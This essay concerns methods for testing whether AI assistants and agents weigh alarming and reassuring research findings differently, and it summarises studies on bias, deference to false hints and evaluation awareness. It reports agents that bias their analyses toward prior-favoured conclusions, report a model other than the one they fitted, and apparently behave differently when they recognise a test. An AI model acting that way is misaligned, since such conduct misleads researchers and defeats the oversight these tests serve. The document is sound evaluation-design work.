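Suppose the assistant rates studies from 0 to 100, and the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The required number is

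pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × 16, or about 125 pairs. A gap of 10 points would take about 31 pairs and a gap of 3 points about 350.

Asking for each rating several times reduces the number of pairs needed. Suppose half the variance comes from chance differences between answers and half from real differences between the studies. If the assistant rates each version five times, the variance falls from 400 to 240, and 75 pairs are enough. Even with unlimited repetition, the tester would need about 63. Ten paraphrases of the customer-service report don't count as ten pairs, because anything peculiar to that study affects all of them.

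If the average gap across 125 pairs is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.5 to +3.5. This result would make an average gap larger than 3.5 in either direction unlikely, but it wouldn't rule out a smaller one.

A large sample also doesn't show whether a gap comes from bias or from a prior. If the reader thinks the customer-service study is equally likely to be sound or worthless, and the rating is the probability that the study is sound, a prior of 45% instead of 50% justifies a gap of +5. A tester who uses 125 pairs to find a gap of 5 points therefore has to know the assistant's priors to within a few points, or use the question about design, for which the justified gap is zero.

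### False alarms and false assurances about code

No preprint appears to report a matched-pair test of an AI assistant on AI safety findings, though AI companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest experiment concerns computer security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models pieces of code with notes from an automatic analyser and asked whether the code was vulnerable to attack. They had falsified some of the notes, either crediting vulnerable code with a safety check it lacked (a false assurance) or reporting that repaired code lacked a check it contained (a false alarm). The models could have refuted both kinds of false note by reading the code.

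DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of vulnerabilities when given true notes about the operations, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, the share of repaired code that the model correctly cleared rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led the model to look for the check and find it. Liu and Gao also measured how often the models' answers disputed the false notes.

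| Model | Disputed false alarms | Disputed false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 80% | 28% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 75% | 39% |
| kimi-k3 | 61% | 24% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 53% | 58% |
| deepseek-flash | 49% | 14% |
| qwen-plus | 36% | 45% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 26% | 7% |

After seeing results from four model configurations, Liu and Gao wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. For each model, they calculated how far false assurances moved its verdicts toward "safe" and subtracted how far false alarms moved its verdicts toward "vulnerable". The average difference was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). The difference was positive for six of the seven models, meaning that false assurances moved their verdicts more than false alarms did.

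The two kinds of note are not a matched pair, so this is not yet asymmetric skepticism as defined here. A false assurance may be harder to refute, because that means establishing that a check is absent, while refuting a false alarm means finding a check that exists. Liu and Gao therefore had deepseek-chat verify each claim in a separate request. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, which suggests that the models could usually refute an assurance but often didn't try. Difficulty may still explain part of the difference, because deepseek-chat refuted every false claim for 48 of 57 pieces of code with false alarms, but for only 36 of 57 with false assurances.

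In the same check, the model wrongly refuted 45% of the analyser's true concerns but only 2% of its true assurances. This looks more like bias, but the concerns and assurances were different statements. A concern may also look unfounded because it covers only what one piece of code guarantees by itself, and code elsewhere may do the checking.

Deference also varied with the sample of code. False assurances did not seem to affect qwen-plus at first, but on a new set of code samples its detection rate fell from 89% with true notes to 78% with false assurances. A tester who writes all the pairs about one kind of study could get a similarly misleading result.

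Choosing a prompt by its results can also mislead. Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims to verify raised its accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new code, the same instruction raised accuracy only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Liu and Gao had picked this instruction as the best of several, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck. A tester who tries several ways of asking for a rating and keeps the one with the largest gap would overestimate the gap in the same way. Choosing the wording on one set of pairs and testing it once on another avoids this problem.

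Liu and Gao also tried something close to a result-blind rating, in which the model judged the code before it saw the notes and then reconsidered. This raised accuracy by 5 points when the model was given the complete set of true notes, but gave little protection against false assurances. The model could change its verdict after seeing the notes, so an early judgment may help more if the assistant has to keep it.

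### Changing the question and keeping the evidence

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, kept the evidence the same and varied the wording of the question. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged which conclusion each answer drew from the trials. Across 6,614 pairs of questions, answers to the positive and negative versions agreed 72.0% of the time. When the models answered the positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time.

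The effect of the wording was about 4 points, much less than the 24% of cases in which a model disagreed with itself on the same question. One reading of each version is therefore weak evidence about any single pair. The effect was larger in four-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. Requests to an assistant should be short and neutral, such as "Assess this study", because "What is wrong with this study?" invites criticism.

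The agreement rate counts contradictions but not their direction, so the experiment can't show whether the models favoured treatments or doubted them. It does show that similar texts can reach opposite conclusions. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, pairs of answers to opposite questions scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than pairs of answers to the same question. A tester who compared two reviews only by how similar their text is could miss a large difference in their conclusions.

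### Evidence that a reader should doubt

An assistant could also treat both studies in a pair alike because it believes everything it reads. Mo and colleagues took 203 clinical questions and the trials needed to answer them, then replaced the real treatments with invented words, other medicines, everyday objects such as bowling balls, or toxic substances such as mustard gas. The nine models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, the replacements raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. The models were uncertain more often without the trials, so they had some relevant knowledge but seldom used it when given the trials.

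Instruction-following may explain part of this. The questions began with "Given these studies", so a model that reported the studies' findings was arguably doing what the user wanted. The models also rarely called the treatments implausible in their written reasoning, but the wording of the questions makes that hard to interpret too.

An assistant can have a scrutiny gap of zero because it never compares findings with background knowledge. To detect this, the tester can add a few reports of results that nobody should accept, such as a rise in deceptive answers from 1% to 99% after one minute of training, or a fall from 99% to 1%. If the assistant rates these findings as likely to be correct as the ordinary ones, its zero gap is not evidence that it weighed the studies fairly.

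### Experiments on motivated reasoning and politics

The human experiments are a poor guide to what models will do. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political studies with ten models. In the originals, people read about policies such as oil drilling or tax cuts, along with cues that encouraged them either to be accurate or to side with their party. No model's answers correlated strongly with the human participants' answers across conditions. For the seven models that completed at least two studies, the average correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.27. Claude 4.5 Haiku left out too many answers for Pate and colleagues to analyse any of its four studies.

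This doesn't show that models are free of directional bias. One of the original studies motivated people by telling them they would have to justify their party affiliation, which doesn't apply to a model without one. A cue more relevant to an assistant, such as a user's hope of releasing a model, could still have an effect.

AI companies already use paired requests to measure political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained two requests for help with the same subject, written from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Conditions were unequal,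 because the two Claude models had a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) with directions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that scores 66% could favor the same side in every uneven pair, which would be a directional bias, or favor each side in half of them, which would not. A test of safety findings should therefore report both the average signed gap between the two sides and the average absolute gap.

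Anthropic's graders judged both answers together, so they were not blind to direction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the gradings, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%, but two models can agree because they share a bias. Models can also apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. An assistant could similarly summarize an alarming study politely without assessing it, so the tester should first try the grader on a few such reviews.

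OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models on about 500 prompts, with five political slants for each of 100 topics. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones, but differences in the prompts' subject matter could also have contributed to this result. On the US-Mexico border, for example, the charged liberal prompt asked about funding and children seeking asylum, while the charged conservative one asked about using the military.

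### Realistic material

Results from short, tidy reports may not carry over to real research. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models discount advice from people who gain by giving it. In short scenarios that stated the adviser's payment and relationship to the listener, the judgments of models without extended reasoning had correlations above 0.78 with a rational standard, compared with 0.32 to 0.72 for reasoning models. When the models judged products from 300 real sponsored messages in YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to additional information that distracted the models. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results.

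An assistant that treats two half-page reports equally might still treat two 40-page reports differently, because it has to choose which details to examine in a long report. Realistic pairs therefore need appendices, irrelevant results and ordinary requests, such as summarizing the report for a meeting.

An assistant may not read the whole report, or open it at all. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. An assistant might open alarming studies to look for faults but accept reassuring ones from the search results alone. A test that pastes the text into the conversation would miss this difference, but giving the assistant a list of files and recording which ones it opens would reveal it.

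An assistant with web access can discover that the study in an invented report doesn't exist. If the test instead uses a real report with its result reversed, the assistant may remember the original from its training data and doubt the altered version for that reason. Unpublished reports avoid both problems, but they can be used only if their authors agree.

How much a bias matters also depends on how often it appears in real use. OpenAI applied its political test to a sample of ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of bias, partly because few users ask slanted questions. By the same reasoning, a gap in how an assistant treats alarming and reassuring findings could matter more in safety research than its size suggests, because assessing such findings is a routine part of that work.

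### When the assistant recognises the test

An assistant may notice that a report is part of a test and behave differently. Round numbers, unknown researchers and requests for a rating out of 100 may make invented safety reports easy to spot, like the AI Security Institute's sabotage scenarios.

Using separate conversations limits how an assistant can use this knowledge. It sees only one version of a study, so to hide a gap between its ratings it has to guess how it would have rated the other. It could still give every study the same moderate score, or leave out objections it would normally raise to an alarming result. The clearly good and bad studies would reveal the uniform scores, and the planted flaws might reveal the missing objections.

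The tester can also run the same pairs in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises experiments that compared models in a monitored "Eval" stage and an unmonitored "Deploy" stage. Most models remained controlled when given prompts designed to bypass their safeguards, but some advanced reasoning models showed moderate deceptive tendencies. Another experiment, closer to the task of judging safety studies, tested whether models mislabelled the safety of outputs to avoid restrictions and found no overt sign that they did.

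If an assistant's gap is zero in the setting that looks like a test and +6 in the ordinary one, the +6 is the better estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use. If the gap is the same in both, the assistant may not be adjusting to tests, or it may have recognised the ordinary setting as a test too. Asking the assistant at the end of each conversation whether the request seemed genuine helps distinguish these explanations, and asking after the rating keeps the question from influencing it. If each setting uses different pairs, detecting a 5-point difference between the two gaps takes about 250 pairs per setting, twice as many as detecting a single 5-point gap.

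## Agents that analyse identical data under different labels

In a matched-pair test, the assistant judges a finished study. Research assistants also analyse data themselves, and their choices, such as which variables to include and when to stop, can bias the result. A tester can check for this bias by giving an agent (a model that can open files and run code) the same numbers several times under different labels. Eddie Yang's *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* is the most direct experiment of this kind and uses labels from medicine, elections and war.

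### Three levels of evidence

Yang calls it a framing effect when an agent's conclusion changes with the label even though the data stay the same. The change may be unrelated to the agent's beliefs. If it favours the agent's prior beliefs, it is a prior-aligned framing effect, which is compatible with sound Bayesian reasoning. Motivated reasoning is selectively searching for, using or evaluating evidence in ways that favour the conclusion the prior supports.

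An experimenter can detect a framing effect by holding the data fixed and changing only the labels. To show that the effect is aligned with the agent's priors, the experimenter must also measure those priors separately. Evidence of motivated reasoning has to come from a record of the analysis, because the conclusions alone may not reveal it, according to Little's equivalence argument.

### Ranking the agents' priors

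Before the agents saw any data, Yang had them choose the more likely of two claims. The medical claims were that COVID-19 vaccination, an unnamed "exposure X" or regular alcohol use increases the risk of pharyngeal (throat) cancer. Three claims make three pairs. With two orders, nine wordings of the question and three phrasings of the claims, that gave 162 comparisons per domain. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the choices into a strength θ for each claim:

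P(agent picks claim j over claim k) = exp(θⱼ) / (exp(θⱼ) + exp(θₖ))

All four agents ranked alcohol first and vaccination last. They also rated manipulation as more likely in Venezuela's 2024 election than in the American one, and a decisive Turkish success against Cyprus as more likely than a Chinese one against Taiwan. The only exception to the expected order was GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of an attack by an unnamed state as the least likely to succeed.

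These strengths rank an agent's beliefs but don't give their probabilities. An agent that puts the alcohol claim at 95% and the vaccine claim at 1% will pick the alcohol claim every time, and so may one that puts them at 51% and 50%. So the strengths predict the direction in which an agent's priors should shift its conclusions, but not the size of the shift.

### The 1,800 runs

The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each analysed ten synthetic datasets per domain, five times under each of three labels, for a total of 1,800 runs.

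- The medical data covered 20,000 invented patients. The agents had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, and it did.
- The election data covered 12,000 to 16,000 polling units. The agents had to decide whether manipulation had moved the margin by more than 0.5 percentage points. The true figure was about 0.9.
- The military data combined 843 records of past conflicts, expert assessments and simulations. The agents had to decide whether an attacker's chance of decisive success was above 50%. It was 58%.

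In all three domains, the agents answered "yes" most often under the label their priors favoured and least often under the label their priors opposed. The difference was largest in medicine, where the share of "yes" answers was higher for alcohol than for vaccines by 84 percentage points for Claude, 70 for Gemini and 88 for GLM. GPT-5.6 Sol was a near exception, because its yes/no answers changed with the label in the election task but hardly changed in medicine and war.

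The medical prompt asked for the agent's "best causal interpretation", so the agent could reasonably use its prior. An analyst with good reason to think that vaccines don't cause throat cancer could answer "no" after seeing one dataset that suggests they do. But a prior doesn't justify analysing the data incorrectly, and the medical data made it possible to detect such errors.

### How an adjustment can hide a harm or invent one

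To find out whether an exposure causes cancer, an analyst must compare people who were otherwise alike. Adjusting for age or earlier illness helps, because these came before the exposure and may affect the risk of cancer. Yang's data also include how often patients saw a doctor and how many medicines they took during follow-up, after the exposure. The exposure may have changed both, so adjusting for them can distort the estimate of its effect.

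Suppose an exposure inflames the throat, and inflammation leads both to cancer and to frequent visits to the doctor. Of 10,000 exposed people, 6,000 visit often, compared with 2,000 of 10,000 unexposed people. In both groups, 4% of frequent visitors and 1% of the others develop cancer. That makes 280 cancers among the exposed and 160 among the unexposed, so the exposure raises the risk by 75%. An analyst who adjusts for visits compares exposed frequent visitors with unexposed frequent visitors, finds that 4% of each group develop cancer, and concludes that the exposure is harmless.

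The same adjustment can also make a harmless exposure look harmful. Suppose the exposure has no effect on cancer, and 200 people in each group develop it. Everyone with cancer sees a doctor often. Among the 9,800 healthy people in each group, half of the unexposed visit often, but only a quarter of the exposed do, because the exposure makes people visit less. The frequent visitors then include 2,650 exposed people, of whom 7.5% have cancer, and 5,100 unexposed people, of whom 3.9% do, so the exposure seems to nearly double the risk.

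Yang built some datasets with a harmful effect and others with no effect. In the harmful-effect data, the correct analysis gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, so the exposure nearly doubles the odds of cancer. Adjusting for the later variables shrinks this estimate. In the null-effect data, used for another 600 runs, the correct analysis shows no effect, and the wrong adjustment suggests harm.

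### Why reversing the truth helps

An agent might adjust for visits in the vaccine runs because of a belief about causes, such as that vaccinated people see doctors more, so doctors find more of their cancers. This would be a mistake in these data, but not a biased one, and the agent would make it whether the adjustment lowered or raised the estimate. An agent looking for a preferred result would adjust for visits in the vaccine runs only when this hides a harm, and in the alcohol runs only when this produces one.

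The table gives the share of runs in which each agent chose the wrong adjustment for its final answer. Each figure is based on 50 runs.

| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No harm, alcohol | No harm, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

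GLM-5.2's choices come closest to what a search for a preferred result would produce. Gemini's choices also reverse, but the evidence is four runs in one design and six in the other. Claude's choices don't reverse, since it never chose the wrong adjustment in the null-effect data. A fixed belief about vaccines doesn't explain Claude's choices either, because the rate at which it chose the wrong adjustment in the vaccine runs fell from 66% to zero when that adjustment raised the estimate.

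Surprise alone might explain the pattern, even if the agent has no preferred result. An agent that finds that a vaccine nearly doubles the odds of throat cancer has reason to suspect its analysis, and it can use the doctor's visits to explain the finding away. It has no such reason when the correct analysis finds no association. Checking a surprising result is reasonable, but the agent should still report the correctly adjusted odds ratio and put its doubts in the conclusion. If it lets those doubts affect the adjustment, the estimate already reflects its prior, and a reader who shares that prior will count it twice.

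Gemini may have reached more of its "no" answers through sound reasoning. It chose the wrong adjustment in only 8% of vaccine runs, which is too few to explain a 70-point difference in its answers. In most of the other vaccine runs, it must have answered "no" for another reason, perhaps because it didn't think the association was causal.

GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the wrong adjustment, and Yang reports that it often applied a fixed rule in its reasoning, regardless of the intermediate results. It still wrongly answered "yes" on the null-effect data in 26% of vaccine runs, 40% of runs with exposure X and 32% of alcohol runs.

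### When an agent stops looking

When an agent stops is also a measure of scrutiny, much like the time Ditto and Lopez's participants spent watching a test strip. Yang counted the commands each agent ran after first fitting the correct model. When the data contained a real harm, Claude ran a further 1.1 commands on average in the alcohol runs and 4.5 in the vaccine runs. The other agents also ran more for vaccines, though GPT-5.6 Sol's counts were almost equal (5.0 and 5.2). When the data contained no effect, Claude, Gemini and GLM ran more commands for alcohol, as motivated reasoning predicts, but Claude's averages were close (1.7 and 1.5).

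Testers can also record the last statistical model an agent fits, but they should record the one it reports as well, because the two can differ. When there was a real harm, GLM's last model contained the wrong adjustment in 4% of alcohol runs and 52% of vaccine runs. When there was no real harm, it did so in 22% of alcohol runs and 4% of vaccine runs. But GLM chose the wrong adjustment for its answer in 40% of the alcohol runs with a real harm, so the model it reported was often not the one it fitted last.

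Yang describes this evidence of motivated reasoning as suggestive. In the logs, the pattern is clearer in medicine than in the other two domains. The data are synthetic, and each agent worked alone, with no user who could challenge its choice of model. These measures also work only if the tester knows the correct analysis.

### Clearer instructions

Yang then gave GLM-5.2 the harmful-effect data with clearer instructions. One version added a sentence stating that the aim was to estimate the total causal effect of the exposure. Another also stated explicitly that the visits and medicines came after the exposure.

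| Instructions | "Yes" for alcohol | "Yes" for vaccine | Gap in points | Gap in odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 12% | 88 | 0.41 |
| Aim stated | 100% | 28% | 72 | 0.33 |
| Aim and timing stated | 100% | 46% | 54 | 0.15 |

The gap in the odds ratio fell by almost two thirds, but the gap in the answers fell by only about two fifths. Clear instructions apparently corrected the analysis more than the conclusion, which the prior could still influence.

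Some of the original gap may have come from a real ambiguity in the outcome. It was first defined as a cancer diagnosis "recorded during the observation period", and people who see doctors more often are more likely to be diagnosed. The clearest version changed the outcome to cancer itself, so an agent had less reason to worry about undetected cases.

### Both harms were alarming

The agents' answers depended much more on their prior beliefs than on whether a finding was alarming. By the definition used here, a finding that alcohol causes cancer and a finding that vaccination causes cancer are both alarming, but Claude, Gemini and GLM readily accepted the first and resisted the second. When the data contained no effect, they still raised false alarms about alcohol in 24%, 46% and 74% of runs respectively, compared with 0%, 2% and 18% for vaccines. A general bias for or against alarming findings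 would have shifted both sets of rates in the same direction.

Yang didn't compare an alarming claim with a reassuring one of equal prior probability, so a smaller bias for or against alarming claims could still exist. The vaccine and alcohol labels also differ in more than prior probability. Developers may have trained their models to be careful with claims that vaccines are dangerous, which could also make an agent resist such a claim.

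A tester could adapt the design to AI safety by using conversations from before and after the customer-service training in the earlier example, for which a prior near 50% is reasonable. The codebook would call the outcome "deceptive answer" in half the runs and "candid answer" in the other half, so the same increase would be alarming under one label and reassuring under the other. As in the medical task, the data would include a variable that the training itself affects, such as answer length, and would come in one version with a real effect and one without. An agent that adjusted for length whenever this removed an alarming result, but not when it removed a reassuring one, would be more skeptical of alarming results. Neither a prior about the training nor a fixed belief about length would explain the difference.

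### Choosing among defensible analyses

Many real datasets can be analysed in more than one reasonable way. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how agents choose among analyses by giving them opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the following rounds, and their choice of which model to report widened the gap further. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as one found among 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same data.

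Little of this was visible in the finished reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them, and the rate was about the same on both sides. A tester who reads only the final report could therefore miss a bias that they would find in the log.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result with the same immigration question. When they gave Claude Code and Codex an anti-immigration belief, the agents changed their methods, but their estimates and verdicts stayed about the same. Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick a single model out of 100, which may have let their beliefs influence the results more, and the two studies also used different language models. Explicitly telling Claude Code to look for support raised the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%. Its estimates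 barely changed, so a tester who compared only the estimates would have missed the effect.

Replaying the agent is a way to test its choices without knowing the correct analysis. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, let an agent choose an analysis, then reset it and run it again on many subsamples of the data. They compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it does so overall:

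selection multiplier = P(same choice, when the result is favourable) / P(same choice)

If an agent repeats its choice in 30% of all subsamples but in 60% of the favourable ones, meaning those with a statistically significant result, the multiplier is 2. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search in one task, yet its multiplier was 2.42. A test for asymmetric skepticism could instead compare the subsamples in which the analysis comes out alarming with those in which it comes out reassuring.

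### False hints to agents that can check

GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent in the medical task but not in a test that required searching. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents, with or without a wrong hypothesis from the user. The hypothesis lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, and the share of runs in which its searches found any counter-evidence fell by 41 points. Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points although it found counter-evidence as often as before, so its mistakes arose after the search, in which documents it opened or how it used them. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) similarly distinguishes bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. Testers should therefore log the searches as well as the conclusions.

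Hints also sway agents that judge other agents' work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judge agents tools to inspect files, query databases and run tests. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found that it had failed or succeeded. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it.

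In one case, an agent moved 200 customer records into a database. With no note attached, the judge confirmed all 200 and passed the work with 99% confidence. When an expert's note said the work had failed, the judge confirmed the same records but failed the work with 70% confidence. An expert's opinion is evidence, so some deference is reasonable. But if the expert is right 90% of the time, the note should lower the odds of success only from 99:1 to 11:1, which is still a 92% chance. The expert would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time to justify 70% confidence in failure.

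In most of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals (67% and 75%), the judge reached the correct conclusion and then gave way to the note. The smaller judges more often invented a reason or stopped checking too soon. The Claude judges' verdicts flipped slightly more often in longer investigations. This may be because harder cases take longer, but the number of commands an agent runs is not enough to show that it used its checks well.

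On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. If failed work counts as the alarming finding, these judges were more easily misled toward alarm than toward reassurance. The task may explain this, since a judge can fail a piece of work over one unmet requirement but must find every requirement met to pass it.

Brown and colleagues also tried a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts. It cut harmful reversals by one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced how often the notes led this judge to correct verdicts it had got wrong on its own, from 30% to 12%.

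### Rationalisation inside the model

A log records what an agent did, but the agent's written reasoning may leave out why it did it. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of rationalisation in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggestion. They called an answer "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept its original answer despite the hint. They used only cases in which the written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

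Probes could predict a motivated answer before the model had written any reasoning. They scored between 65% and 82% across models, datasets and kinds of hint, where guessing would score 50%. These early probes distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full reasoning, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

Committing early to an answer is not by itself a sign of bias. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could decode the final answers of two much larger models from their activations well before a monitor reading the text could identify them, especially on easy recall questions. The models may simply have known the answers to those questions.

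To use probes on safety research, a tester could compare an agent's conclusions about the same data under a neutral label and a real one, mark the runs in which the real label changed the conclusion, and train a probe on them. This requires access to the model's activations, which for most leading models only the developer has. Probes that work on multiple-choice questions with explicit hints also may not work on a long analysis without hints. At best, the probe would detect that the label changed the conclusion. It could not distinguish a mistake from a change caused by a justified prior.

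## Measuring how far confidence moves in each direction

A quality rating shows what an assistant thinks of a study, but not how far the study changed its mind. To measure that change, as Gerber and Green recommend, a tester can ask the assistant for the probability of a harm, show it a finding and ask again. The tester then compares the change after an alarming finding with the change after an equally strong reassuring one.

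### Asking before and after

Each matched pair needs three estimates from the assistant. For the customer-service study, the tester asks how likely it is that such training makes a model more deceptive, once without the study, once with the alarming version and once with the reassuring version. The tester starts a new conversation each time, because an assistant that can see its earlier answer may stay close to it.

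The tester also has to know how far an unbiased reader would move. The simplest way to establish this is to state the error rates in the report. For example, the two possible results of the earlier evaluation, which is right 80% of the time, should change the odds by a factor of four in opposite directions. The tester should also ask the assistant to take the stated rates as given, and check afterwards which rates it used.

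### Why percentage points mislead

Suppose an unbiased assistant starts at 10% and sees either an alarming result that multiplies the odds by four or a reassuring result that divides them by four. The alarming result moves it to 30.8%, a change of 20.8 percentage points, and the reassuring result moves it to 2.7%, a change of 7.3 points. Measuring in percentage points would therefore make the assistant seem to take alarms almost three times as seriously, even though both results changed the odds by the same factor.

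One common correction divides each change by the headroom, which is how far the probability could have moved in that direction. From 10%, an estimate can rise by 90 points or fall by 10. The table shows both measures for an unbiased reader at four priors.

| Prior | After alarming result | After reassuring result | Points up | Points down | Share of headroom, up | Share of headroom, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
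| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 20.8 | 7.3 | 23% | 73% |
| 30% | 63.2% | 9.7% | 33.2 | 20.3 | 47% | 68% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 7.3 | 20.8 | 73% | 23% |

The headroom correction overcorrects. With it, the same unbiased reader, starting at 10%, appears to take reassurance three times as seriously as alarm. Both measures are balanced only at a prior of 50%. At any other prior, they are biased in opposite directions.

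### An asymmetry index in log-odds

Logarithms solve the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The log-odds shift is

shift = ln(odds after) − ln(odds before)

For an unbiased reader, this equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whatever the prior. In every row of the table, the shift is +1.39 after the alarming result and −1.39 after the reassuring one. The two shifts can be combined into an index:

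asymmetry index = −(shift after alarming finding + shift after reassuring finding)

An unbiased reader scores zero when the alarming and reassuring findings are equally strong. A positive index means the assistant's confidence moves less on alarming findings than on reassuring ones. The scrutiny gap uses the same sign convention.

Suppose an assistant's confidence starts at 10% and moves to 20% after the alarming result or to 3% after the reassuring one. The alarming result multiplies its odds by 2.25 and the reassuring result divides them by 3.6, so the log-odds shifts are +0.81 and −1.28. The index is +0.47, which means the assistant doubts alarming evidence more. Percentage points would suggest the opposite, because confidence moves 10 points after the alarming result and only 7 after the reassuring one.

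The index doesn't measure general caution, so the tester should also report the average size of the two shifts. An assistant that doubles the odds when it should quadruple them, and halves them when it should quarter them, underreacts to both findings but has an index of zero. If the findings are not equally strong, an unbiased reader's index is not zero, and the tester has to subtract it from the assistant's. In the earlier hazard test, with factors of 16 and 4.75, an unbiased reader's index is about −1.2.

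A weakness of the index is that it counts the first estimate twice, once in each shift. If the assistant in the example had given the same later answers but started at 7%, its index would be −0.31. Starting at 15% would make it +1.39. A tester who asks for the prior only once could easily get the direction of the bias wrong, especially with assistants that have a large Skew.

Rounding can distort the comparison at low probabilities. Suppose equally strong alarming and reassuring evidence should move an unbiased assistant from 2% to 7.5% and 0.5%, respectively. If it answers in whole percentages, it may say 8% and 1%, which looks like a full response to the alarming evidence and half a response to the reassuring evidence. If it rounds down to 0%, the log-odds shift is infinite. Using claims with priors between about 20% and 80% avoids most of these problems.

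### The dispute over good and bad news

Psychologists have argued for years about whether a before-and-after test of this kind measures a bias or creates one. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, reported that people learn more from good news than from bad. In the standard version of the task, participants estimate their own chance of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or serious illness. They then see how common each misfortune is among people like them and estimate their own chance again. In the 2011 study, 79% of participants moved their estimates further toward the true figure when it was lower than their guess than when it was higher.

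Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, replied that the method could produce the result. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* explains their argument that even perfectly rational people would look optimistic in these tests, because misfortunes tend to be uncommon. Suppose 10% of people experience some misfortune. Someone who guessed 5% is 5 points too low, and someone who guessed 40% is 30 points too high. If both move halfway to the true figure, the first moves 2.5 points after bad news and the second moves 15 points after good news.

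Another objection is that the experiment can classify good news as bad. Suppose a woman puts her own risk of robbery at 10% because she lives in a quiet area, and thinks the average risk is 40%. She then learns that the average is 30%. The experiment compares 30% with her own 10% and classifies this as bad news, although the world is safer than she thought. Shah and colleagues' benchmark handles this by keeping the ratio between her own odds and the average person's odds fixed. Her odds were 1 to 9 and the average person's were 2 to 3, a ratio of one sixth. With an average of 30%, her new odds should be 3/7 × 1/6, or 1 to 14, so she should lower her estimate to about 7%, which the experiment would score as a move in the wrong direction.

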